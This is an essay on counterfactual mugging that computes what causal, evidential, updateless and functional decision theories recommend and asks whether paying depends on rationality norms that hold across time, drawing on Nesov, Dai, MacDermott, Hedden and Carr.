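# Counterfactual mugging: does a reason to pay depend on norms that hold across time?

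## The case and the question it is used to test

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should pursue its goals when it is unsure how events will turn out. The agent learns of a deal that almost anyone would accept in advance, but only after the outcome that would have earned it a profit has failed to occur. Philosophers and computer scientists use the case to distinguish rival rules of rational choice, because the agent should pay under some rules and refuse under others.

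Vladimir Nesov (2009) set out the case in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. A predictor called Omega, which never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and in this tails branch Omega asks you for $100. In the heads branch, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are the kind of agent who hands over the $100 when asked for it after tails. Omega can work out what you would do if asked, even when it never asks.

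Nesov first looks at the deal from a point before the toss. The two branches are then equally likely, and an agent who would pay can expect

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

An agent who would refuse pays nothing if the coin lands tails and receives nothing if it lands heads, so its expected payoff is $0. *Ex ante*, before anyone knows the coin's result, being a payer is worth $4,950 more than being a refuser.

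You, however, are choosing *ex post*, after the coin has landed tails. If you pay, you lose $100 and get nothing in return. If you refuse, you keep your money and nobody punishes you. Nesov adds stipulations to rule out the usual side benefits of paying, such as that you will never meet the predictor again. You could have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads, and you know it didn't.

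If you had known about the deal before the coin was tossed, you could have made sure that you would pay. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you refuse the predictor's request. After tails you would lose $100 by paying or $1,000 by refusing, so even a thoroughly selfish agent would pay. Fixing your later action in advance like this is called binding yourself. In Nesov's case you had no chance to sign a contract or make a promise, because you learned of the deal and the coin's result together. Nesov ends by asking whether giving up the $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as "winning", his test of a rational decision.

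A similar deal was described before Nesov's. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported a story he had heard from Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day. The traveller can give the beggar a penny or keep it. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a penny had he met a beggar instead. Von Korff favoured a rule on which you plan all your future decisions to maximise expected utility as you judge it now, and then stick to the plan. A traveller who follows that rule gives the penny, as long as neither meeting is too improbable. Easwaran found this behaviour very odd, though he granted that it was the best overall plan for someone who does not yet know whom he will meet. Von Korff replied that if this were the only way to get food, everyone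 would see the generous doing well, and generosity would spread.

Giving is easier to justify in von Korff's story than in Nesov's case. Von Korff's traveller goes out again tomorrow and can adopt his plan before he sets off, whereas Nesov's agent has only one encounter and no earlier plan.

The problem can also arise without a supernatural or otherwise strange predictor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent. Alice draws a card, high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob does best by stating his true belief, and he is good at reasoning about Alice. They play once, and Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says zero and she loses nothing. But if Alice shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she would have lost a dollar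 with a high card. If she hides the card in both cases, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents whichever card she draws. Her expected loss is 25 cents if she always hides and 50 cents if she shows low cards. So when Alice hides her low card, she loses 25 cents that she could have kept, and she would have benefited from hiding only if she had drawn a high card.

### Expected value, and how an act bears on an outcome

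The sums above are expected values, found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Decision theorists usually speak of expected utility, where utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, but in counterfactual mugging dollars can stand in for utility. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the traditional method as a weighted average over possible states of the world, which must be independent of the acts. For example, a student deciding whether to revise for an exam cannot use "I pass" and "I fail" as states with fixed probabilities, because revising changes the chance of passing.

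Decision theorists disagree about what kind of dependence matters here, and the two best-known rules come from that disagreement. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The probabilities of the outcomes vary with the act, and CDT, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, takes that dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that is the best news, meaning the act with the highest expected value given that the agent does it. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the two quantities as follows, with *U* for utility, *D* for the decision and *Obs* for whatever the agent has observed:

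- CDT: E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*), *Obs*]
- EDT: E[*U* | *D* = *d*, *Obs*]

The "do" marks an intervention. One imagines setting the act to *d* from outside, so that the act is not evidence about its own causes. Without the "do", the act counts as evidence like any other fact.

The difference shows in Newcomb's problem, the older puzzle from which much of this literature developed. You may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who has been right in 99% of past cases has already predicted your choice. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the $1 million is inside. The expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000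 = $11,000. CDT recommends taking both, because your choice cannot change what is in the boxes, and taking both leaves you $1,000 richer whatever the predictor did. The two rules can disagree when an act is evidence for something it does not cause.

### Updating, policies and updateless choice

In counterfactual mugging, unlike in the standard Newcomb problem, you choose after learning how things turned out. To update on evidence is to revise your probabilities in light of what you have learned. Before the toss, you gave tails a probability of one half. The predictor asks for money only after tails, so its request raises that probability to 1, and paying then has an expected value of −$100. A rule is updateful if the agent following it chooses using probabilities revised in this way. The standard forms of CDT and EDT are both updateful, as the *Obs* in each formula indicates.

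A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. "If the forecast is for rain, take the umbrella; otherwise leave it at home" is a policy, and a person can assess it as a whole before looking at the forecast. In counterfactual mugging, only the request for $100 calls for a decision, so the policies to compare are paying when asked and refusing when asked.

Updateless choice means choosing by probabilities that one has not revised on what one has observed. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the procedure in a compact form. Before it looks at any input, the agent considers every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs and computes

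EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *E*, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*. It picks the mapping with the highest total, *f*\*. When an input *X* arrives, the agent returns *f*\*(*X*) and has no need to calculate again. Put "pay when asked" and "refuse when asked" in place of *f*, and the totals are Nesov's $4,950 and $0.

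MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent that evaluates policies instead of acts must also stop conditioning on its observations. Otherwise, in the mugging, it will give tails a probability of 1 when it compares the two policies, and will still value "pay when asked" at −$100.

The idea goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai imagined an AI that can access its own source code and whose decision algorithm must choose an output for each input. Counterfactual mugging was his first example. In his model the agent starts with $100. If its algorithm pays, it ends with $0 in the tails branch and $10,100 in the heads branch, an average of $5,050. If its algorithm refuses, it ends with $100 in both. The gap is again $4,950, if the predictor is accurate enough. The algorithm receives the request for money as an input, but the weight on each branch stays at one half.

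An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In Dai's next example, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn with five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the ball will be red. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, so after one red ball is drawn the agent says four ninths, as an ordinary updater would. Updateless and updateful agents act differently only in special cases, where what an agent does after one observation affects how well it fares, or would have fared, after another.

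An agent's reasons for choosing this way can be explained differently. Demski and Garrabrant gloss the updateless recommendation as "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". Dai's original statement doesn't mention an earlier self, only an algorithm, a set of programs whose execution the algorithm has preferences about, and a weight for each way they might run. The agent hands over the $100 on both accounts, but for quite different reasons.

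### Norms at one time and norms across time

Philosophers who study rationality distinguish synchronic norms, which depend only on an agent's state at one time, from diachronic norms, which depend on how the agent's states or acts at different times fit together. A man who believes that his keys are in the kitchen, and also that they are nowhere in the house, violates a synchronic norm, whatever he believed yesterday. A possible violation of a diachronic norm is a woman who decides on Monday to take the train on Friday, learns nothing new in the meantime, and on Friday drives instead. There may be nothing wrong with her state on either day taken alone. If she has made a mistake, it lies in the mismatch between the two.

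Philosophers draw the same distinction when they study rational degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* covers coherence among one's present probabilities and the choice of starting probabilities under synchronic norms, and covers diachronic norms under a separate heading. The familiar rule for updating on evidence is usually stated as a diachronic norm, since it relates an agent's probabilities after learning something to those it had before.

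Suppose the predictor has just asked the agent for $100. Payers and refusers can agree on the expected value of paying, as calculated before the coin toss. They can also agree that the agent should have bound itself to pay if it had the chance. They disagree about an agent that had no such chance and already knows the result. The question is what reason this agent has to pay now, and whether every good statement of that reason requires its present choice to fit with an earlier self. If so, paying rests on a diachronic norm, and people who accept time-slice rationality, the view that all basic requirements of rationality are synchronic, will have to refuse. If some good statement of the reason draws only on the agent's present state, they can consistently pay.

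Defenders of paying have several answers. One is that the agent should do what an earlier self would have committed it to do, had that self known of the deal. Another is that the agent should choose by a prior, a set of probabilities that does not take the coin's result into account, whether or not the agent ever actually had those probabilities. A third is that the choices are correlated. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) says that your decision "logically affects" both the heads branch and the tails branch, so in deciding after tails you also settle what the predictor finds when it works out your response in the heads branch. A fourth is that the agent should care about what happens in the heads branch, even though that branch never came about. Finally, if the predictor predicts by simulating people, an agent that hears the request may doubt whether it is the real person after tails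 or a simulated one after heads, whose payment would bring the real person $10,000.

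## Stating the case and computing what each decision rule recommends

### What the stipulations rule out

A defence of paying is interesting only if the agent has no ordinary reason to pay. Nesov's stipulations remove those reasons, and dropping a stipulation brings back the reasons it removed.

The deal is offered only once, and you will never see the predictor again. Suppose instead that you expect to meet it once more, and that its next prediction will depend on what you do now. A second round is worth $4,950 on average to someone whom the predictor expects to pay, so even CDT would recommend paying $100 now.

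In the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader gives an everyday version of the puzzle that brings back a similar reason. Lottery organisers call at your house while you are out. They have two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. Your friend Bob buys a ticket on your behalf, picks the wrong one, and later asks you for his $100. The first people to reply thought you should repay him, but another reader pointed out that you have a long relationship with Bob and the $100 is an investment in it. The story also lacks the link between the two outcomes that makes Nesov's case strange, because nothing suggests that Bob would have withheld the prize from a friend who wouldn't have repaid him.

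The predictor is also assumed to be honest. If it might be lying, you have an obvious reason to refuse, since anyone can ask for $100 and tell a story about a coin. But you might also have a reason to pay, because the coin may really have landed heads and the request may be a test, with $10,000 for those who pass. If the chance of that is above 1%, paying has a positive expected value through its effects alone. Nesov's readers found that honesty is harder to take for granted when the stakes are high. One changed the request from $100 to fifteen murders, and another replied that you would more likely have gone insane than have met such a being. Someone who refuses at those stakes may doubt the set-up, in which case their refusal is weak evidence of which decision rule they accept.

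Nesov's agent has made no commitment, and it did not know of the deal before the toss. A contract or a promise would have made refusing worse for the agent. If it had merely known of the deal, it could have resolved to pay. Many people think that a resolution gives you some reason to follow through, at least when nothing unforeseen has happened, and tails would not have been unforeseen because the agent would have planned for both results. Anyone who has read about counterfactual mugging is therefore in a different position from Nesov's agent, since they can decide today how they will respond to such requests.

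Nesov's remaining stipulation concerns the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in its own branch of reality. If the predictor tossed a quantum coin and you are a payer, a real version of you would collect $10,000 in about half of the branches. Paying would then look like a small sacrifice that goes with a large gain for someone very like you. Nesov therefore assumes that the coin lands the same way in almost all branches, and that you do not care about the rest.

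The calculation only requires that heads and tails were equally likely as far as you knew, so the coin need not be physically random. In one comment's example, the predictor will toss the coin a thousand years from now, already foresees tails, and asks for your $100 today. A reply adds that the predictor must not have used its foreknowledge to decide whether to offer the deal. If it made the offer only when it foresaw tails, nobody would ever receive the $10,000, and paying would be a bad policy from the start.

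With the ordinary reasons gone, an unusual payoff structure remains. *Decision Theory is multifaceted* draws the problem as a tree that splits at the coin toss, with a choice only on the tails side. In an ordinary decision tree, the payoff at the end of a path depends only on what happened along that path, so you can find the best plan by solving each part separately. In counterfactual mugging, what you receive after heads depends on what you would do after tails. If you solve the tails side separately, you will refuse, because refusing reduces your payoff only on the heads side.

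### Why the better-known cases are less pure

In several other decision theory puzzles, an agent benefits from being disposed to do something that looks wasteful when the time comes. In most of them, an agent who does it typically ends up better off in the actual world. In Newcomb's problem, the clearest example, people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1 million, and they choose without knowing what they are giving up.

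In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, you can see what is in both boxes before you choose. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor has put $1 million in the second if and only if it predicted that you would take only the second box on seeing it full. Suppose you see the million. Leaving the $1,000 behind now costs you exactly $1,000, and your choice gives you no further evidence about what the boxes contain, so EDT joins CDT in recommending both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that an agent who follows this advice can expect $11,000, while an agent who has bound itself to leave the $1,000 whenever it sees the million can expect $990,010. They add that an agent can do just as well without binding itself if it acts as it would have bound itself to act.

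In transparent Newcomb, as in counterfactual mugging, the agent gives up money for no further gain. But the agent who forgoes the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb still gets $1 million, and the million is there because the agent is the kind that forgoes the $1,000.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, works in the same way. You are stranded in the desert, and a selfish driver who reads people very well will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him when you arrive. Once you are in town, he cannot make you pay, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. Agents who follow either theory mostly die in the desert, while those who pay lose some money but survive.

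Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a blackmail case in which an AI does better if it is disposed to refuse. The AI has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can predict it perfectly has written a virus that, once released, will cost him and the AI at least $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million within a day. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this, so he releases it. If the AI is disposed to refuse, he never releases the virus, and the AI loses nothing.

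In each of these cases, the agent with the recommended disposition can point to a benefit it actually received. Philosophers often taunt people who take both boxes by asking, "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" In counterfactual mugging, refusers can ask payers the same question. Among the agents whom the predictor asks for $100, every payer ends up $100 poorer than every refuser, however accurate the predictor is. Payers do better on average only if we also count the agents whose coins landed heads. A thousand payers, each with a separate coin, would then gain about $4,950 each on average. But Nesov's agent has only one coin, which landed tails, so its reason to pay can't be that payers in its position do well.

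### The verdicts, computed

Under CDT, you hold the result of the toss fixed and consider what paying would cause, which is a loss of $100. Under EDT, you consider what paying would be evidence for. Paying is strong evidence that the predictor would have rewarded you after heads, but you are certain that the coin landed tails, so this evidence doesn't increase the amount you expect to receive. EDT therefore also values paying at −$100, even though it favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

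One can also evaluate the policy "pay when asked" instead of the single act. Its value depends on which probability of tails one uses.

| What the agent compares | Probability of tails | Pay | Refuse | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, by their causal effects (CDT) | 1 | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| Acts, by their value as news (EDT) | 1 | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| Policies, judged after tails | 1 | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
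| Policies, judged before the toss | ½ | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |

The third row has the same numbers as the first two, so choosing policies is not enough to make paying the best option. The agent must also keep its original probabilities.

This is easy to miss because many writers treat the two changes as one. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "policy selection" for the kind of procedure McAllister sets out. They call it updateless because the agent picks its policy before it updates, so their definition already includes unrevised probabilities. They trace the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier and mention a similar procedure by Christopher Meacham, who gives his own formula for it.

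Soares and Fallenstein also argue that policy selection is better because agents that select policies outperform agents that choose by their observations whenever the two methods disagree. A policy selector can always adopt the policy of acting as an updating agent would, but an updating agent can't always act on the best policy. The claim that policy selectors do better is correct if performance means expected payoff before the observation. If it means payoff given what the agent has observed, the refuser in counterfactual mugging outperforms the payer by $100. People who disagree about the mugging disagree about which measure should guide an agent that has already seen the result, so the argument will persuade only those who already accept the first.

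Whether an updateless agent pays depends on the amounts and the odds. One of Nesov's readers swapped the amounts, so that the predictor asks for $10,000 after tails and would have given a payer only $100 after heads. With a fair coin, the policy of paying is then worth −$4,950, and an updateless agent refuses. Another reader also changed the chance of being asked for the $10,000 to one in a billion, with a payer otherwise receiving $100. The policy of paying is then worth almost exactly $100, so an updateless agent that is asked would hand over $10,000 because of a $100 reward it didn't get. The same calculation gives $4,950 in Nesov's original case, and anyone who accepts it as a guide to action there should be prepared to accept this result too.

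### Two choices that every theory makes

Decision theories differ in which kind of dependence between choice and outcome they take into account, and in whether the agent conditions on what it has observed. These two differences are easy to confuse. MacDermott and colleagues separate them using what they call mechanised causal graphs.

An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the agent's decision, the prediction and the payoff, with arrows for causal influence. A mechanised graph adds a node for each of the mechanisms that determine their values. The mechanism for the decision is the agent's decision rule. One arrow runs from the rule to the decision, and another runs from the rule towards the prediction, because the predictor studies the rule.

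CDT intervenes on the decision, which cuts the arrow from rule to decision. The decision then carries no information about the prediction, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. EDT conditions on the decision and leaves the arrow in place. The decision is then evidence about the rule, and through it about the prediction, so EDT recommends taking one box. You can also intervene on the rule itself, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

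Fitting counterfactual mugging into this scheme requires a node for the coin, because the prediction affects your payoff only if the coin lands heads. If you fix the coin at tails, the path from your rule through the prediction to your payoff makes no difference. Only the path through your act remains, and on that path paying costs $100, whether you condition on the act, intervene on it, or intervene on the rule. If you leave the coin unfixed, the path through the prediction adds an expected $5,000.

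MacDermott and colleagues remark that it is somewhat difficult to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent that conditions on its observations behaves differently when it chooses a rule instead of an act, so they prefer the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

They also distinguish two kinds of causal dependence, physical and logical. The difference matters when an agent faces an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the copy cooperates. If your choice has no influence on the copy, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so you should defect. But both players run the same program, and it cannot output "cooperate" for one and "defect" for the other. On a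 logical view of causation, your choice settles what the program outputs wherever it runs, so cooperating is better because you get 2 instead of 1.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent should choose how it would like every instance of its decision function to behave. MacDermott and colleagues analyse FDT as logical dependence combined with updatelessness. A theory can combine any of three kinds of dependence (evidential, causal or logical) with either updating or not updating, which gives six theories. The verdicts in this table are theirs, except for those in the last column, which come from applying their formulas to counterfactual mugging.

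| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Dilemma with a copy | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect | Refuse |
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect | Pay |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | Pay |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | Pay |

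The verdict in counterfactual mugging depends entirely on whether the agent updates, while in the dilemma with a copy it depends entirely on which kind of dependence the theory counts. A person can accept everything FDT implies about copies and predictors and still refuse to pay, because they think a decision should take account of what one knows.

Yudkowsky's earlier theory, timeless decision theory, is closest to this combination. It treats the agent as choosing the output of an algorithm that may run in several places, but on the usual reading the agent still updates its probabilities on what it sees. The agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem, cooperates with its copy, and refuses to pay the predictor.

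Updateless CDT pays without appealing to logical dependence, as long as the agent's rule is among the physical causes of the prediction. That condition fails in a second blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein, in which the researcher steals the AI's original source code before the AI can modify itself. The AI's present decision has no causal effect on the stolen copy, so updateless CDT gives in to the blackmail. By the same reasoning, an updateless CDT agent should refuse to pay a predictor that worked from an old copy of the agent, because its present rule would not be a cause of the prediction. FDT can handle such cases, but according to MacDermott and colleagues, nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would find out what depends logically on its choice. They suggest that updateless EDT, which needs only ordinary correlations, is probably an adequate substitute.

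### How accurate the predictor has to be

Nesov's predictor is never wrong, but counterfactual mugging needs only a predictor slightly better than chance. Some of Nesov's readers thought a perfect predictor made such puzzles meaningless. In a discussion of Newcomb's problem, one of them cited Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no general method can work out what every possible program will do. Another replied that many particular programs are still predictable.

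Let *a* be the probability that the predictor is right about you, and suppose that it is equally reliable about payers and refusers. A payer loses $100 after tails, and after heads receives the reward with probability *a*. A refuser loses nothing after tails, and after heads receives the reward only if the predictor makes a mistake. Before the toss, the two policies are worth

- paying: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × *a* × $10,000 = $5,000*a* − $50
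- refusing: 0.5 × (1 − *a*) × $10,000 = $5,000 − $5,000*a*

Paying is the better policy when 10,000*a* > 5,050, or *a* > 0.505. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, paying is worth $4,450 and refusing is worth $500. A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* gives the same 50.5% threshold for a version of Newcomb's problem in which the large prize is 100 times the small one. The thresholds match because the reward in the mugging is also 100 times the cost. A larger reward would move the threshold closer to one half.

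The assumption of equal reliability matters because paying is worthwhile only if payers receive the reward more often than refusers do when the coin lands heads. With Nesov's amounts, the difference must be more than one percentage point. If 98% of people are payers, a predictor that expects everyone to pay is right 98% of the time. But it also gives $10,000 to every refuser whose coin lands heads, so nobody gains by being a payer.

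None of this affects an agent who chooses by updated probabilities. After tails, paying costs $100 at every level of accuracy.

### The objection from Nomega

The $4,950 figure also assumes that only the predictor's behaviour depends on your policy. In the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader introduced a rival called No-mega, or Nomega, which is as trustworthy as the predictor and asks you for nothing. Nomega gives you $10,000 if it works out that you would have refused to pay the predictor in Nesov's case.

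The reader then imagined a box with a number *p* written on it. When you open the box, Nomega comes out with probability *p*. Otherwise the predictor comes out, tosses its coin and proceeds as usual. Before you open the box, the policy of paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is better only if

*p* < 4,950 / 14,950 ≈ 0.331.

If the two beings are equally likely, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing $5,000. (Another reader's threshold was 9/29, or about 0.310, because he set the payment at $1,000.)

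An updateless agent that knew about the box should follow this calculation. The objection is that we are all in a similar position, since a being that rewards refusers is as easy to imagine as one that rewards payers. Before meeting either, an agent seems to have no reason to prepare for the predictor in particular.

Nesov replied that you commit yourself to paying only in "exactly the situation I described", not to giving $100 to anyone who asks. He is right that a policy can be as specific as you like. But Nomega rewards people who would refuse in exactly that situation, so a more specific policy doesn't avoid the problem. The reply works only if Nesov's description also fixes the probabilities and excludes Nomega. This is a reasonable way to read a thought experiment. When we discuss Newcomb's problem, we don't normally consider whether another being outside the room might pay $5 million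 to people who take both boxes.

Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that the outcome depends on whether Nomega predicts what he would do if he knew about Nomega or what he would do if he didn't. If the prediction is about an agent that knows about the box, that agent can take *p* into account, refuse the predictor when *p* is high, and collect the $10,000. If it is instead about an agent that has never heard of Nomega, the agent loses the reward because of something it could not have considered.

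Someone else argued that the problem disappears once you meet the predictor, because you are then almost certain that it exists, while Nomega is as improbable as before. Another reader noticed that this reply relies on updating. If the agent may use the fact that it has met the predictor, it is hard to see why it may not also use the fact that the coin landed tails, in which case it should refuse to pay. If it may use neither fact, it has to choose by the probabilities it held before it knew which being it would meet.

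An updateless agent can answer without updating if it has reason to think Nomega less likely than the predictor from the start. Nomega's description has to include the predictor's whole deal as well as Nomega's own rule, so starting probabilities that favour simpler hypotheses will make the predictor more likely. Imaginary beings also tend to cancel each other out. For example, the commenters soon invented a Metanomega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have paid. If Nomega and Metanomega each have probability *p*, their rewards balance exactly, and paying is better by (1 − 2*p*) × $4,950, which is positive unless the predictor has no chance of appearing.

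These answers make Nomega much less threatening, but they also show how much an updateless agent's choice depends on its starting probabilities. An updating agent can ignore most imaginary beings once it sees which one it faces, while an updateless agent must always give each of them some weight. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge a related limit, that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations.

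The $4,950 figure is calculated for an agent who is certain that this predictor exists and offers this deal but does not know how the coin landed, and Nesov's agent was never in that position.

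## Telling a norm across time from a norm at one time

The agent can arrive at the $4,950 in two ways. It can defer to the judgement its earlier self made before the toss, treating that judgement as still having authority. Or it can do the calculation now, leaving out its knowledge of how the coin landed. The arithmetic is the same, but only deferring to an earlier self requires a norm that holds across time.

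We can tell which kind of norm a defence of paying relies on by holding the agent's present state fixed and varying its past. The present state includes everything the agent now believes, wants, intends and seems to remember. The past includes what it once believed, planned or promised, and whether it existed before the predictor spoke. If the defence implies that the agent should pay given one past but may refuse given another, it relies on a diachronic norm. If what the agent should do is the same for every past, the norm is synchronic, even if its defenders describe it in terms of what the agent would have agreed to yesterday.

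A norm could pass this test and still give your earlier self an authority that nobody else has. For example, "Pay if you now believe that your earlier self would have wanted you to" depends only on a present belief, but it gives your earlier self that authority. So one should also replace the earlier self with another person who had the same information and goals. If the reason to pay disappears, it depended on a special relation to yourself.

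### What time-slice theorists claim

Both parts of the test come from a debate about time slices. A time slice is a person as they are at a single moment. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* (2015), Sarah Moss defines time-slice epistemology as the view that there are no essentially diachronic norms of rationality. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Brian Hedden divides his version into two theses. Synchronicity is the thesis that the attitudes you ought to have at a time do not directly depend on your attitudes at other times. Impartiality is the thesis that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

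Under the principle of Reflection, you should adopt now the beliefs you expect to have later. This is compatible with Synchronicity, because it depends on what you now expect, but it violates Impartiality, because it singles out your own future self. Hedden would replace Reflection with a rule that you should defer to anyone you think is rational and has strictly more evidence than you, whether that is yourself next week or a weather forecaster. When the predictor asks for $100, the agent knows how the coin landed. The agent's earlier self did not know this and so had less evidence, which means Hedden's rule gives the agent no reason to defer to that earlier self.

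Hedden's paper is about belief, but counterfactual mugging is about action. His book *Reasons without Persons* (2015) extends the view to action. On this view, what it is rational to do now should not depend on your past beliefs or actions, because they are not part of your current perspective. Hedden (2017) writes that how you are at other times "plays no special role" in what rationality requires of you now. The past can still matter indirectly. If you remember making a promise, that memory is part of your present state and may give you a reason to keep the promise.

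Diachronic norms can have a narrow or a wide scope. Take the woman who decides on Monday to travel by train on Friday. According to a narrow-scope norm, if she decided on Monday to take the train, then on Friday she ought to take it, even if the decision was foolish. A wide-scope norm forbids only the combination of deciding on Monday to take the train and not taking it on Friday. Either may be permissible by itself. By Friday she can't undo Monday's decision, so she violates both norms unless she takes the train. Hedden rejects both kinds of norm. Applied to resolutions to pay, neither would give Nesov's agent a reason to pay, because that agent never made any resolution.

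### Hedden's arguments

Hedden argues from puzzle cases about personal identity. In one, a teletransporter in New York scans a woman called Pre, destroys her body and creates two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as Lefty, as Righty, as both or as neither. But if Lefty then learns something new, we seem to need only Lefty's present evidence to work out what she ought to believe. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for updating, your new probability for a claim should equal your old probability for it given what you have learned. This ties Lefty to Pre's probabilities only if Lefty is Pre, so it makes what Lefty ought to believe depend on the dispute about identity.

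His other argument starts from a mild internalism, on which being rational means thinking sensibly given your own perspective. Your perspective consists of your present mental states, so your past can affect what is rational for you only through them. Hedden illustrates this with a case from Frank Arntzenius. A fair coin decides whether you travel to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, the guardians there replace your memory of the journey with a memory of the mountains when you arrive. Suppose you go by the mountains. On the way you are rightly certain of your route. After you arrive, you would have the same memories whichever way you had come, so your confidence that you came by the mountains should drop to one half. But conditionalization requires you to stay certain, because you learned nothing new on arrival.

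In its place Hedden proposes Synchronic Conditionalization. Let *P* be the uniquely rational prior and *E* your total evidence at a given time. Your probability at that time for any claim *H* should then be

*P*(*H* | *E*).

*P* represents how plausible each claim is before any evidence. It is often called an ur-prior, and nobody needs to have ever actually held these probabilities. If you have evidence *E*₁ and then learn *E*₂, the rule changes your probabilities exactly as conditionalization would, because conditioning *P* on both at once gives the same result as conditioning on one and then the other. If you forget something, you condition *P* on the evidence that remains. Your beliefs therefore stay stable as long as your evidence does, without a norm that directly requires stability.

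The proposal depends on Uniqueness, the claim that any body of evidence makes exactly one state of belief rational. If several priors were permissible, you could switch between them from one moment to the next without violating the rule. For people who reject Uniqueness, Hedden mentions a fallback norm against being disposed, at any time, to abandon your present probabilities for others, though it doesn't forbid actually abandoning them.

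The best-known argument for conditionalization is that people who violate it will accept bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose you think *E* is 50% likely and *H* is 75% likely given *E*, but would put *H* at only 65% after learning *E*. A bookie can offer you these bets, each of which you will regard as fair when he offers it:

- now: win $25 if *E* and *H* are both true, lose $75 if *E* is true and *H* is false
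- now: win $5 if *E* is true, lose $5 if it is false
- later, only if you learn that *E* is true: lose $35 if *H* is true, win $65 if it is false

You lose $5 in every case. If *E* and *H* are both true, for instance, you win $25 and $5 and lose $35. The bookie only needs to add a cent to each offer to make you positively want to accept.

Hedden accepts the arithmetic but thinks the argument begs the question. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people can each act rationally and end up with a result that both like less than another they could have had. Anyone who says this cannot happen to two time slices of one person has already assumed that the slices owe each other something that separate people do not. A time-slice theorist can treat the mugging the same way. If an agent would have accepted the deal before the toss but refuses to pay after it, the pattern looks bad as a whole, but it does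 not follow that the slice with the $100 is making a mistake.

### Carr's and Podgorski's replies

Hedden begins his paper with Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his mind about the right interpretation of quantum mechanics several times in one day, with no new evidence. Given Uniqueness, at most one of Frank's opinions fits his evidence, so Hedden can criticise him.

Jennifer Carr, in *Don't Stop Believing*, describes someone who is harder to criticise. Most of this person's beliefs change at random every minute. A minute ago she would have said she was from Orlando, now she says Paris, and in another minute she will say Guelph. At each instant her beliefs fit together and satisfy every other synchronic norm. If there are no diachronic norms, she is ideally rational, which Carr finds incredible. One might answer that her evidence changes along with her beliefs. Carr replies that this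 depends on what evidence is. If it consists of what she knows, it changes because her beliefs do, so the change in evidence does little to excuse her. If it consists of her experiences at the moment, it is too little to support most of what anyone believes.

Carr's most serious objection is that time-slice views permit people to discard evidence. For example, a man with strong views about whether capital punishment deters crime learns of a study that counts against them. He then involuntarily loses all trace of the study, and his confidence doesn't change. From then on, his belief may fit all the evidence he still has. Carr takes this to be a standard example of irrationality that only a diachronic norm can explain.

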